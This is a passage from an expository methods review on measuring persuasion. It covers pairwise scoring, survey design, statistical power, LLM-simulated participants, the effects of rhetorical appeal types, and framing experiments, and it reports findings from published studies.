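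Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose judges compare three arguments, A, B and C, in pairs, 60 times per pair. A beats B 40 times, B beats C 40 times, and A beats C 48 times. If C's score is set to 0, B's score is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, because the odds of B beating C are 2 to 1. The odds of A beating B are also 2 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by the same amount, which makes it 1.39 after rounding. These scores predict that A will beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 48 times out of 60, which matches the judges' choices.

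| Argument | Bradley–Terry score | Possible effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 1 point |
| B | 0.69 | 4 points |
| C | 0 | 2 points |

The pairwise choices are consistent with the effects in the last column. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so a score of zero doesn't mean "no effect", and even the top argument might persuade nobody. Some sets of choices also don't fit a single scale. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40 to 20, all three arguments get the same score.

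Bamberger and colleagues checked their model judge against human choices, which tests only how well it predicts people's preferences.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In *DeliberationBench*, 44% of participants said that their chats about US politics had changed their views. Pollsters often ask this sort of question. In 2017, one asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely".

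Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that people often answer such questions by reporting how much they support someone, not how much their support has changed. They call this response substitution. If they are right, many of the 29% meant that they supported Moore anyway. Graham and Coppock tested the question by asking about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator from Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans (57%) said it made no difference.

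A randomised comparison gave nearly the opposite result. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats (0.02 points on a seven-point scale, standard error 0.32), presumably because few would have supported him without it. Among Republicans it lowered support by 2 points (standard error 0.33).

Graham and Coppock repeated the comparison for ten pieces of information, looking at Democrats and Republicans separately. The direct question gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 cases. They recommend a counterfactual question, which asks people for their present view and then for the answer they would have given without the information. This gave the wrong direction in 3 of 20 cases, and in two of those three, according to the paper's later *Errata*, neither the experiment nor the question showed an effect distinguishable from zero. People still judged the size of effects poorly. Their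 answers about Cornish implied a drop of about half a point among Democrats and only 1 point among Republicans. The counterfactual question is therefore most useful for events that a researcher can't randomise, such as a scandal everyone has already heard about.

### How many readers an experiment needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Power is the probability that an experiment finds a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs

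*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the difference to detect. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the additional 0.84 makes sure that 80% of estimates get that far. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 1 point, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 625, or 9,800 people per group. Adjusting for an earlier answer that correlates at 0.8 with the later one, as in the plastics example, removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance and cuts the requirement to about 3,500.

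Smaller experiments can miss real differences, and they can also exaggerate or reverse the ones they detect. With 400 people per group who weren't asked their views beforehand, an estimate has to reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 1 point, every significant result will either exaggerate it at least threefold or have the wrong sign.

Detecting an interaction between two features takes far more people than detecting the average effect of one. In the gull experiment, half the readers see a single case and half a statistic, and half of each group also read an emotional sentence saying that the birds had starved slowly. To estimate the average effect of the single case, the researcher compares the half who saw it with the half who saw the statistic. To learn whether the emotional sentence strengthens that effect, the researcher estimates the effect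 separately for readers who saw the sentence and readers who didn't, then subtracts one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only half the readers, and the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

| What the experiment should detect | Total readers, asked afterwards only | Total readers, adjusting for an earlier answer |
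|---|---|---|
| Effect of one feature, 1 point | 19,600 | 7,100 |
| Interaction of two features, 1 point | 78,400 | 28,200 |
| Interaction of two features, half a point | 313,600 | 112,900 |

### What can distort the comparison

People who rate a plastic-bag ban, read an argument for it and then rate it again can easily guess what change the researcher hopes to see, and may report it even if their view hasn't changed. Such demand effects inflate the difference from a control group that read nothing. They matter less when an experiment compares two persuasive texts that make its purpose equally obvious. Researchers can disguise the purpose by asking about several issues but presenting an argument on only one, or by asking the first question in a separate survey some days earlier. They can also test for demand effects by telling a random half of the participants the hypothesis and seeing whether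 their answers differ from the other half's. Asking participants to rate their agreement after every turn of a conversation, as some experiments do, makes the purpose harder to hide.

An earlier answer can also act as an anchor, since people who remember choosing 60 may choose it again to seem consistent. If a third of each group did this whatever they read, a true difference of 1 point would shrink to 0.67, and the study would underestimate the effect. Asking beforehand would still require fewer participants. Detecting 0.67 points with the adjustment takes about 7,900 people per group, compared with 9,800 to detect the full 1 point without the early question. A gap of a few days makes the first answer harder to remember. Researchers can also ask the early question to a random half of the participants and compare the effects in the two halves.

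Unequal dropout is a more serious problem, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable. Suppose support is measured from 0 to 100, the control group averages 55, and a text has no effect. If 40 of the text's 400 readers find it irritating and close the survey, and their support averages 15, the remaining 360 average 59.4. The text then appears to add 4.4 points. The researcher can calculate the range of possible effects by filling in the missing answers with extreme values. The group's average would be 53.5 if all 40 had answered 0, and 63.5 if they had all answered 100. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −1.5 to 8.5 points, before allowing for chance.

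Assigning people to groups as late as possible helps, because people who drop out often do so early. In the online study *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 39 of 430 recruits didn't finish on time, and 33 of those left at the consent form or during the first of three topics.

The control task should take about as long as the persuasive one, or tiredness and dropout will differ between the groups. A neutral chat was especially important in *DeliberationBench*, because half the topics concerned chatbots and just using one might change someone's opinion of chatbots. Travel was a safe subject for that chat, but in an experiment on plastic waste, a chat about beach holidays could influence the control group's answers.

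Finally, effects can fade. One text may add 6 points when measured a minute after reading but only 3 a month later, while another may add 4 points both times. To measure this, researchers have to question both the readers and the control group again, and some participants won't return, so dropout is again a problem.

### Can models stand in for people?

An experiment with 28,000 readers is expensive, so researchers have tried simulating them. They give a language model a description of a person, show it the text and ask it to answer as that person would.

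Language models have predicted the results of some experiments well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, its predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies not in the training data.

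A high correlation across such varied experiments shows that a model can distinguish large effects from small ones, but not necessarily two versions of a paragraph whose effects differ by 1 point. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are accurate, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

Language models standing in for human participants can get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models' ratings with those of 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI-generated credibility label. Across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label, the changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 and were of similar size. A small Llama model also got the direction of the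 overall effect right, but the labels accounted for about 17% of the otherwise unexplained variation in its ratings, compared with 0.3% in people's. A label is a much simpler cue than an argument, so this was a fairly easy test.

Models have done worse at reproducing how individuals respond to other people's opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play 341 participants from an earlier study, using the participants' demographic details and personality scores. The participants had rated statements about immigration or fuel, seen other people's ratings and could then revise their own. The models revised their ratings more than people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the surrounding opinions more closely. The models' changes correlated only weakly with those of the individuals they were playing.

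Pohl and colleagues tested arguments rather than bare ratings. Their 391 British participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models then simulated every participant. When given a participant's real first answer, five of the six showed no systematic bias in predicting the second. This is the study's best evidence that models can simulate participants. The predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average on a five-point scale, and the models changed their answers more often than people did but in smaller steps. When the models also had to predict the first answer, all six failed. Removing the demographic and personality details from the prompts made no consistent difference.

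Half of Pohl and colleagues' participants saw each statement in a reversed wording, which made no significant difference to how far participants' views moved. Their support for basic income fell by 0.43 points under one wording and 0.36 under the other. Participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash moved by 0.54 points under one wording and 0.05 under the other. Testing only simulated participants would therefore have shown an effect of wording that real participants didn't show.

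The biggest problem for studies of rhetoric is that models and people find different arguments convincing. Pohl and colleagues asked both to rank the comments they had read, and the rankings were essentially unrelated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge every reply as if they were the poster. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No judge could score 1, because a person's reaction depends partly on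 mood and posters may not read every reply carefully.

However, the errors followed a pattern. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, but replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post did better with people and worse with models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Palta and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which the supporting arguments that lowered people's ratings of correct answers raised the models' ratings. Anyone who used simulated readers to search for the most persuasive structure could therefore choose one that persuades models rather than people.

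Newer models may do better. In Pohl and colleagues' tests, larger models usually made smaller errors than smaller ones from the same family, although newer and more capable models weren't always more accurate. To find out whether a particular model can rank a particular set of texts, researchers have to test some of those texts on people.

Researchers can also use simulated answers alongside those of real participants. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study methods that combine a model's predictions with people's answers. Like a participant's earlier answer, a prediction can account for some of the variation between people, so an experiment with accurate predictions needs fewer participants. Poor predictions add little precision, but the estimate still rests on a randomised comparison between people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026)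 proposes that researchers read the reasoning of simulated participants before surveying people, to check whether different groups are likely to understand a question in the same way.

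## What rhetorical structure and type of appeal do

A politician defending a policy can quote an expert, attack the other side's motives, appeal to fairness or use a metaphor. Most experiments test one such appeal, on one issue, against a text that lacks it, so they don't show whether quoting an expert would persuade more people than using a metaphor. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) compared 14 types of appeal across 12 British policy issues, including a third runway at Heathrow airport and a tax on sugar.

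### 336 arguments from British politics

The researchers prepared one argument of each type for each side of every issue, 336 in total (14 × 12 × 2). They adapted many from debates in Parliament and wrote the rest in the same style. On a proposal to close large shops on Boxing Day, the appeal to authority cited a shopworkers' union on how long opening hours affect families at Christmas. The ad hominem argument, an attack on opponents instead of their case, was that supporters of Boxing Day trading get rich by exploiting their workers.

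In June 2019, the polling company YouGov showed 3,317 people a pair of arguments on each of four issues and asked which was more persuasive, which gave 13,268 comparisons. In half of the pairs, one argument supported a policy and the other opposed it, while in the other half both arguments took the same side. People called the two arguments "about the same" 28% of the time. Each argument appeared in only 79 pairs on average, but each type of argument appeared about 1,900 times.

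To analyse the choices, Blumenau and Lauderdale added a second level to the Bradley–Terry model. They split the strength *α* of an argument into three parts:

*α* = *δ* + *μ* + *ν*

Here *δ* is the advantage a text gets from arguing for that side of that issue, since people tend to prefer arguments they already agree with. *μ* is the average strength of the type, and *ν* is how much stronger or weaker this text is than that average. The model also estimates how widely *ν* varies within each type. Statisticians call this a multilevel model because it nests texts within types.

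Such a model helps to distinguish good texts from those that scored well by chance. Suppose the true scores of texts of one type have a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points to each text's score. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, which is larger than the true variation between the texts. The model corrects for this by moving each score towards the average for its type, in this case keeping 3²/5², or 36%, of the distance. A text that scored 10 points above average would be estimated at 3.6 points above average.

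Appeals to authority ranked strongest. The table lists the other types from strongest to weakest, with the model's probability that authority is stronger than each one on average.

| Type of appeal | Probability that authority is stronger |
|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | 0.83 |
| National greatness | 0.80 |
| Side effects | 0.86 |
| Crisis | 0.86 |
| Fairness | 0.81 |
| Comparison with other countries | 0.83 |
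| Morality | 0.87 |
| Common sense | 0.91 |
| History | 0.98 |
| Populism | 0.99 |
| Public opinion | 0.98 |
| Metaphor | above 0.99 |
| Ad hominem attack | above 0.99 |

Authority has only a 0.53 probability of being the strongest of the 14 types, though chance alone would give 0.07. The data can't reliably order the eight types ranked from costs and benefits down to common sense. Metaphor and ad hominem attacks are clearly the weakest. Public opinion, the next weakest type, has a 0.97 probability of being stronger than metaphor.

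Blumenau and Lauderdale checked whether seven other features of the texts, including readability, tone and emotional language, could explain the ranking. Only length clearly mattered, with longer arguments doing somewhat better. The metaphors and ad hominem attacks were a little shorter than average, but adjusting for length barely changed the results. The researchers also concede that they and the politicians may be bad at ad hominem attacks, and that metaphors may work better when spoken. The published list of texts seems to mislabel two metaphors about the third runway. One calls the airport a "beating heart" that needs no expansion but is listed as an argument for the runway, and the other calls it a "clogged artery" that expansion would treat but is listed as an argument against. If the survey used the same labels, these texts may have lowered metaphor's score, but they are only two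 of the 24 metaphor texts.

Texts of the same type differed from one another much more than the types differed on average. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and taxing sugar, and among the weakest for extending surveillance and closing shops on Boxing Day. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Part of this variation comes from how well a type suits an issue, since types that worked well for a policy also tended to work well against it (a correlation of 0.44).

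Arguments that were strong for one audience tended to be strong for others. Argument strength correlated at 0.94 between people with and without degrees, and at 0.79 between Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum. The lowest correlation, 0.46, was between Conservative and Labour voters.

### From ratings to changed attitudes

All these results concern what people rate as persuasive, so in February 2020 Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 new respondents. On each of two issues, respondents read one paragraph for the policy and one against it, then said whether they supported it, opposed it or were not sure. Some saw the two or three highest-rated arguments in favour and the lowest-rated arguments against. Others saw the lowest-rated arguments in favour and the highest-rated arguments against.

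On all 12 issues, support was higher among people who saw the stronger case in favour, and the difference was statistically significant on most of them. On a scale where "against" is 0, "not sure" is 50 and "for" is 100, the largest difference was 19 points, for the sugar tax (95% interval 13 to 24). Five other issues had differences of more than 10 points. The average difference across issues was about 7 points in a model that adjusted for paragraph length. Effects on attitudes were also larger for issues with a wider gap in ratings.

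Ratings seem to do better here than in O'Keefe's review, where they did little better than chance, but the second experiment compared the best arguments with the worst, on both sides at once. Ratings could be accurate enough for that and still not show which of two decent leaflets is better. The experiment also had no control group, so it measures only the difference between the two sets of arguments.

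It also doesn't show that authority changes more minds than metaphor, because the paragraphs combined arguments of different types, each chosen for its own rating. The ranking of the 14 types is still based on what people said they found persuasive.

### Why one text per type is not enough

Suppose a researcher compares authority with metaphor using one text of each, and the effects on agreement of texts of the same type have a standard deviation of 3 points. Even if the researcher measured both effects perfectly, the difference between the two texts would be a poor estimate of the average difference between the types, with a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. With 24 texts of each type, the number Blumenau and Lauderdale used, the standard error falls to √(3²/24 + 3²/24), or about 0.9 points.

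Adding participants can't remove this error, because it only makes the measurements of the same texts more precise. The next table also includes the error from readers, assuming individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person reads one text.

| Texts per type | Standard error with 400 readers per type | With 4,000 | With 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
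| 24 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With one text per type, a hundredfold increase in readers barely reduces the error, whereas spreading the original 400 readers over 24 texts more than halves it. The analysis must also account for variation between texts. With one text and 40,000 readers per type, the usual formula, which includes only variation between readers, would give a standard error of 0.2 points. That is right for a claim about those two texts but far too small for a claim about authority and metaphor in general.

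The researcher would need about 141 texts of each type to detect an average difference of 1 point between two types with 80% power, even with unlimited readers. With 300 texts of each type, about 6,700 readers per type (about 22 per text) would be enough if the analysis adjusts for earlier answers, as in the plastics example. A language model could write all 600 texts.

The assumed figure of 3 points may be too high for short policy messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that such messages typically move support by 2 to 4 points in total. If texts of one type differed by 1 point, the error would be 1.4 points with one text per type and 0.3 points with 24. Researchers can also reduce the error by writing the texts in pairs, since two versions of the same argument share many of its strengths and weaknesses. With the 3-point figure, a correlation of 0.5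 between the effects of the two versions would lower the error for a single pair from 4.2 to 3 points.

### Objections, conclusions and stories

Most older experiments used one text per condition, but meta-analyses have pooled the results of hundreds of them. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each about a different choice in writing a message. Together they cover 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

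They express the difference between two versions of a message as a correlation, *r*. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.10 means that the group averages differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points on a 0–100 scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. A positive number in the table favours the first option named.

| Choice | Studies | Average *r* (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
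|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning opposing arguments or ignoring them | 107 | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Stating the conclusion or leaving it out | 17 | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.18) | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Specific or general recommendation | 18 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Explicit or implicit reasoning | 18 | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.20) | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Naming sources or not | 13 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | −0.11 to 0.25 |
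| Story or another format | 34 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Statistics or a story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Metaphor or none | 91 | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The confidence interval concerns only the average effect. The prediction interval shows where the effect in a new, similar study would probably lie, which is what someone writing a leaflet needs to know. Stating the conclusion helps on average, but if its effects follow a bell curve, the prediction interval implies that leaving the conclusion out would work better in more than one in five new studies.

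The zero in the first row combines two opposite effects. A two-sided message can answer the objection it raises, as the concession in the plastics example does, or only mention it. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, which separated the two types. Messages that answered the objection were more persuasive than one-sided messages (*r* = 0.08, 42 studies), and messages that only mentioned it were less persuasive (*r* = −0.05, 65 studies). On the 0–100 scale, these effects are a gain of about 4 points and a loss of about 2.5.

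*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared three types of argument using 17 messages. Messages that raised objections and answered them were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that raised objections without answering them. The effects were consistent across the messages.

The experiments give little support to leaving the conclusion unstated, which some writers do because they fear sounding pushy or want readers to reach it themselves. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, the advantage of an explicit conclusion didn't depend on how educated the audience was or on whether it already agreed. Advertising seems to be an exception. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) cites a meta-analysis that found no such benefit in adverts, where the conclusion "buy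 this product" is obvious anyway. The benefit of naming sources may also be limited to good sources, since most of the experiments used those.

Stories do slightly better than messages in other formats, but those messages may contain no statistics. For printed stories, the average advantage over other formats was 0.055, and the prediction interval extended down to −0.127. When experiments compared stories directly with statistical evidence, the statistics did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researcher with the two paragraphs about gulls can't use these results to choose between them.

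Metaphors did badly in the British experiment but have a small positive average effect here, where the comparison is different. These studies mostly compared arguments that had a metaphor with arguments that didn't, whereas Blumenau and Lauderdale compared metaphors with an expert's opinion or an estimate of costs. A metaphor, such as calling an airport a beating heart, may strengthen an argument that already gives a reason, but it's a weak substitute for the reason.

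### How much can a writer rely on these rules?

Rhetorical structure and type of appeal have very little effect on persuasion, according to O'Keefe and Hoeken. The median of the 30 average effects was an *r* of 0.10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included both positive and negative values. O'Keefe and Hoeken advise writers to choose the option that does better on average, but to expect only a small gain and sometimes a loss.

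O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether each choice works under the right conditions, which an average over all conditions could hide, by looking at subsets of studies, such as those using printed stories. Even when they took the condition with the largest effect for each choice, the median effect was only 0.13. The prediction intervals still included zero for 97% of the 93 effects under a single condition and 99% of the 214 effects under two conditions at once.

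That test has gaps, because only half of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine even one condition, and the conditions were ones that are easy to code from a published report. Subtler conditions might matter more. Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007) made a similar case in response to an earlier meta-analysis of health messages that stress either the advantages of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. They argued that newer approaches to such messages were promising. One later idea is that stressing the disadvantages works better when people see the recommended behaviour as risky. O'Keefe and Hoeken find the evidence for this mixed, though they accept that better research on conditions could overturn their conclusion.

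They also point out that two messages may both persuade well even when the difference between them is small, and that a small advantage can decide a close election.

Two of the 30 choices had consistently positive effects. One was giving more evidence. The other was "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique in which someone words a request oddly and then immediately recasts it as a good deal. It had the largest average effect, 0.29, but the 14 studies had only 1,106 participants in total.

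The older averages may be too high. An *r* of 0.10 converts to 5 points on a 0–100 scale, which is larger than the whole effect of a typical policy message written by a language model. Some of this gap could come from the topics, since many of the older studies concerned health or shopping. But the median study in the meta-analyses had 161 participants, which gives only about a 25% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10. If researchers published their significant results and not the others, the averages would exaggerate the true effects, as O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge.

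Both reviews of the evidence suggest that a campaign will probably gain more by writing many arguments and testing them on people than by following a rule about which type to use. Whether a text appeals to authority or tells a story does little to predict how well it will work, but individual texts can still differ a great deal, as the 19-point difference on the sugar tax shows.

### Messages written by language models

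Few experiments have randomly varied the structure or type of appeal in single messages written by language models and then measured whether people's beliefs changed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found seven studies of any kind that met its criteria, and their outcomes ranged from attitude change to perceived effectiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised eight strategies and measured attitudes, but mostly in conversations.

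The closest match is *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which varied how detailed an AI's answer was and how confident it sounded. Participants gave their view before and after reading the answer. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people most towards the AI's position. Overconfident answers also moved people's views, but were less likely to make them switch sides. The texts answered questions instead of arguing for a policy, so the results may not carry over to campaign leaflets. They still suggest measuring agreement on a scale and also counting how many people switch sides, since the tone that shifts views most may not be the one that causes the most switches.

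Emotional appeals have had disappointing results so far. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read personalised letters about climate change from a future person or a future child, or were in a control group. The letters did not significantly change fear, hope, guilt or motivation. The child's letter made people slightly less relaxed about the future, and people who felt less relaxed supported climate policy more. But the experiment randomised the letters, not the feelings, so the link between feeling less relaxed and supporting climate policy could run the other way. People who support climate policy may be less relaxed because they worry about the climate.

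*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used language models to change the emotional intensity of English and German arguments while preserving their meaning. In more than half of the cases, people's ratings of how convincing an argument was didn't change. When they did change, emotion raised them more often than it lowered them. This method isolates the effect of emotion better than comparing a sad story with a table of figures, but the study didn't measure whether the arguments changed people's beliefs.

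Argyle et al. (2025) used language models to test two popular theories of persuasion. One holds that messages work better when they suit the individual reader, and the other that they work better when they make the reader think the issue through. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), debates in which a model relied on statistics were about as persuasive as fixed arguments, while debates that combined statistics with personalisation were more persuasive than debates that used only one of the two.

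Evidence from conversations seems to disagree with the British experiment about appeals to authority. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) examined how belief change related to the three classical appeals, to reason, emotion and credibility. Heavier use of credibility was associated with less persuasion, both among its 32 participants and in an earlier dataset of 750 debates. Appeals to reason and emotion showed no clear relationship with persuasion. But nobody had randomised the appeals, and a persuader may turn to credentials when a conversation is already going badly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had weakened mentioned the AI's facts and reasoning far more often than its expertise, though people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

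An appeal to authority often also gives the reader information. In the British experiment, one argument against the third runway cited Greenpeace for the claim that expansion would raise emissions beyond internationally agreed levels. A reader could be responding to the name or to the claim about emissions. Researchers could separate these effects by varying the name and the claim independently across many issues.

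## What the choice of frame does

A campaigner who decides to quote an expert must still choose what the expert will talk about. Greenpeace could oppose a third runway at Heathrow because of its emissions, its noise or its cost. Researchers call this choice a frame. They also use the word for the choice between two ways of stating one fact, such as how many people a treatment will save or how many it won't. Druckman (2001) illustrates the two meanings with examples about a disease and a rally.

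### The same facts in different words

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. Participants chose between a programme whose result was certain and one whose result was risky. One group read the results described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
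|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 will be saved: 72% chose this | One-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved, otherwise nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 will die: 22% chose this | One-in-three chance that nobody will die, otherwise all 600: 78% |

Saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups had the same choice. But the share choosing the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the wording mentioned deaths. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples in 2014 and found the same pattern, but the effect was roughly half as large.

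This is equivalence framing, which changes the wording but not the facts. Readers may still take the two wordings to mean different things. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, since it leaves the other 400 unmentioned. David Mandel found in 2014 that the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly", though Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found that it survived such clarifications. In a review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as sensible responses to messages that communicate different information.

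Wording can also affect whether people believe a statistic. *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which people judged negatively worded statistics to be truer than positively worded ones, although this depended on the opinions they already held. A leaflet that says 60% of bottles escape recycling might therefore seem more credible than one that says 40% get recycled.

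The disease problem led to the idea that health messages should stress losses when the recommended behaviour feels risky and gains when it feels safe. A cancer test feels risky because it may bring bad news, while using sunscreen feels safe. Two meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen found tiny differences in the predicted directions. Gain messages did better at promoting disease prevention (*r* = 0.03, 93 studies), and loss messages did better at promoting detection (*r* = 0.04, 53 studies). Those are differences of about 1.5 and 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) analysed behaviour separately from attitudes and intentions. Gain messages had a small advantage for preventive behaviour (*r* = 0.08) but no significant one for attitudes or intentions.

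The same kind of frame can raise support for a policy and make people less likely to act. In two experiments described in Druckman's 2022 review, Levine and Kline found that warnings about health and food shortages raised support for clean energy policies, while similar warnings made people less likely to take actions such as joining a climate group. The suggested reason is that thinking about losses also reminds people how little time and money they have.

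### Different considerations

A message about healthy skin and a message about skin cancer differ in content as well as wording. This difference is even clearer in most political arguments. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note that almost no political science research on framing has examined equivalent descriptions of actual problems. Politicians on opposite sides have little reason to give the public exactly the same information.

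In 1997 Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the Klan's rallies. This is emphasis framing, also called issue framing or topical framing.

Viewers of the second report could learn that the rally might end in a fight, which might never occur to viewers of the first. The town-budget version of the plastics argument also informs readers that towns pay to clear the waste. Such an experiment therefore can't show that emphasis, rather than new information, changed people's answers.

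Nelson and Willey wanted to reserve the word "framing" for messages that reorganise what people already know. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, objects that the same news story can remind one viewer that rallies turn violent and teach it to another, so whether the story counts as a frame would depend on who was watching. He proposes defining a frame by its text and measuring its psychological effect separately.

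Testing the effect of emphasis alone requires a tighter design. Both texts could contain the same facts about the rally, for and against, and differ only in a sentence that calls either free speech or safety the real issue. Alternatively, a researcher can vary the frame and the facts separately. Druckman and Bolsen (2011) did something close to this with carbon nanotubes, a material with possible uses in energy. Participants read either that nanotubes would lower energy costs or that they might harm health, with or without a scientific finding, such as mice reacting to nanotubes as they would to asbestos. The frames shifted attitudes with or without a finding, but they affected people's intentions to use the technology only when a finding was included. Even without a finding, though, the frames conveyed information. Anyone who had never heard of nanotubes would have learned from the health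 frame that they might be dangerous.

### How a frame could change an answer

In the expectancy-value model, an attitude is the sum of a person's judgements, each multiplied by its weight. Different changes to the judgements or the weights can therefore produce the same attitude.

Suppose a resident scores a planned rally from −10 to +10 on each consideration. Before watching the news, the resident gives it +6 for free speech and −2 for safety. The two scores have equal weight, so the resident's attitude is their average, 2. A report about public order then lowers the attitude to 0. Any of the last three rows could explain the drop.

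| | Free speech | Safety | Cost of policing | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 6 × 0.5 | −2 × 0.5 | not considered | 2 |
| Safety matters more | 6 × 0.25 | −2 × 0.75 | not considered | 0 |
| Violence seems likelier | 6 × 0.5 | −6 × 0.5 | not considered | 0 |
| Cost comes into it | 6 × 0.4 | −2 × 0.4 | −8 × 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is ambiguous because the arithmetic is the same under two explanations. The resident may have already known that policing is expensive but not thought of it, in which case the report made an existing belief more accessible, or the report may have supplied a new belief.

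According to Slothuus, the researchers who had tested accessibility directly by 2008 had found no support for it. The evidence that frames change the importance people give to considerations was much better and came from several issues, including welfare and doctor-assisted suicide. In his own experiment on attitudes to social welfare, frames changed both the importance and the content of considerations among people who followed politics moderately closely or whose political values were weak. Among the most politically aware, frames changed only importance, which makes sense if well-informed people have already heard most of the arguments. The least aware and people with strong values showed no framing effect.

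To separate the mechanisms, a researcher needs a different measurement for each:

- For weights, participants can rate how important safety and free speech are to their view of the rally.
- For beliefs, they can estimate the chance of violence or the cost of policing.
- For accessibility, they can list whatever comes to mind, or the researcher can time how quickly they recognise words such as "violence".

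Experimenters need to survey participants some days before the report to find out whether a belief is new, because asking about policing costs just before the report would bring those costs to mind.

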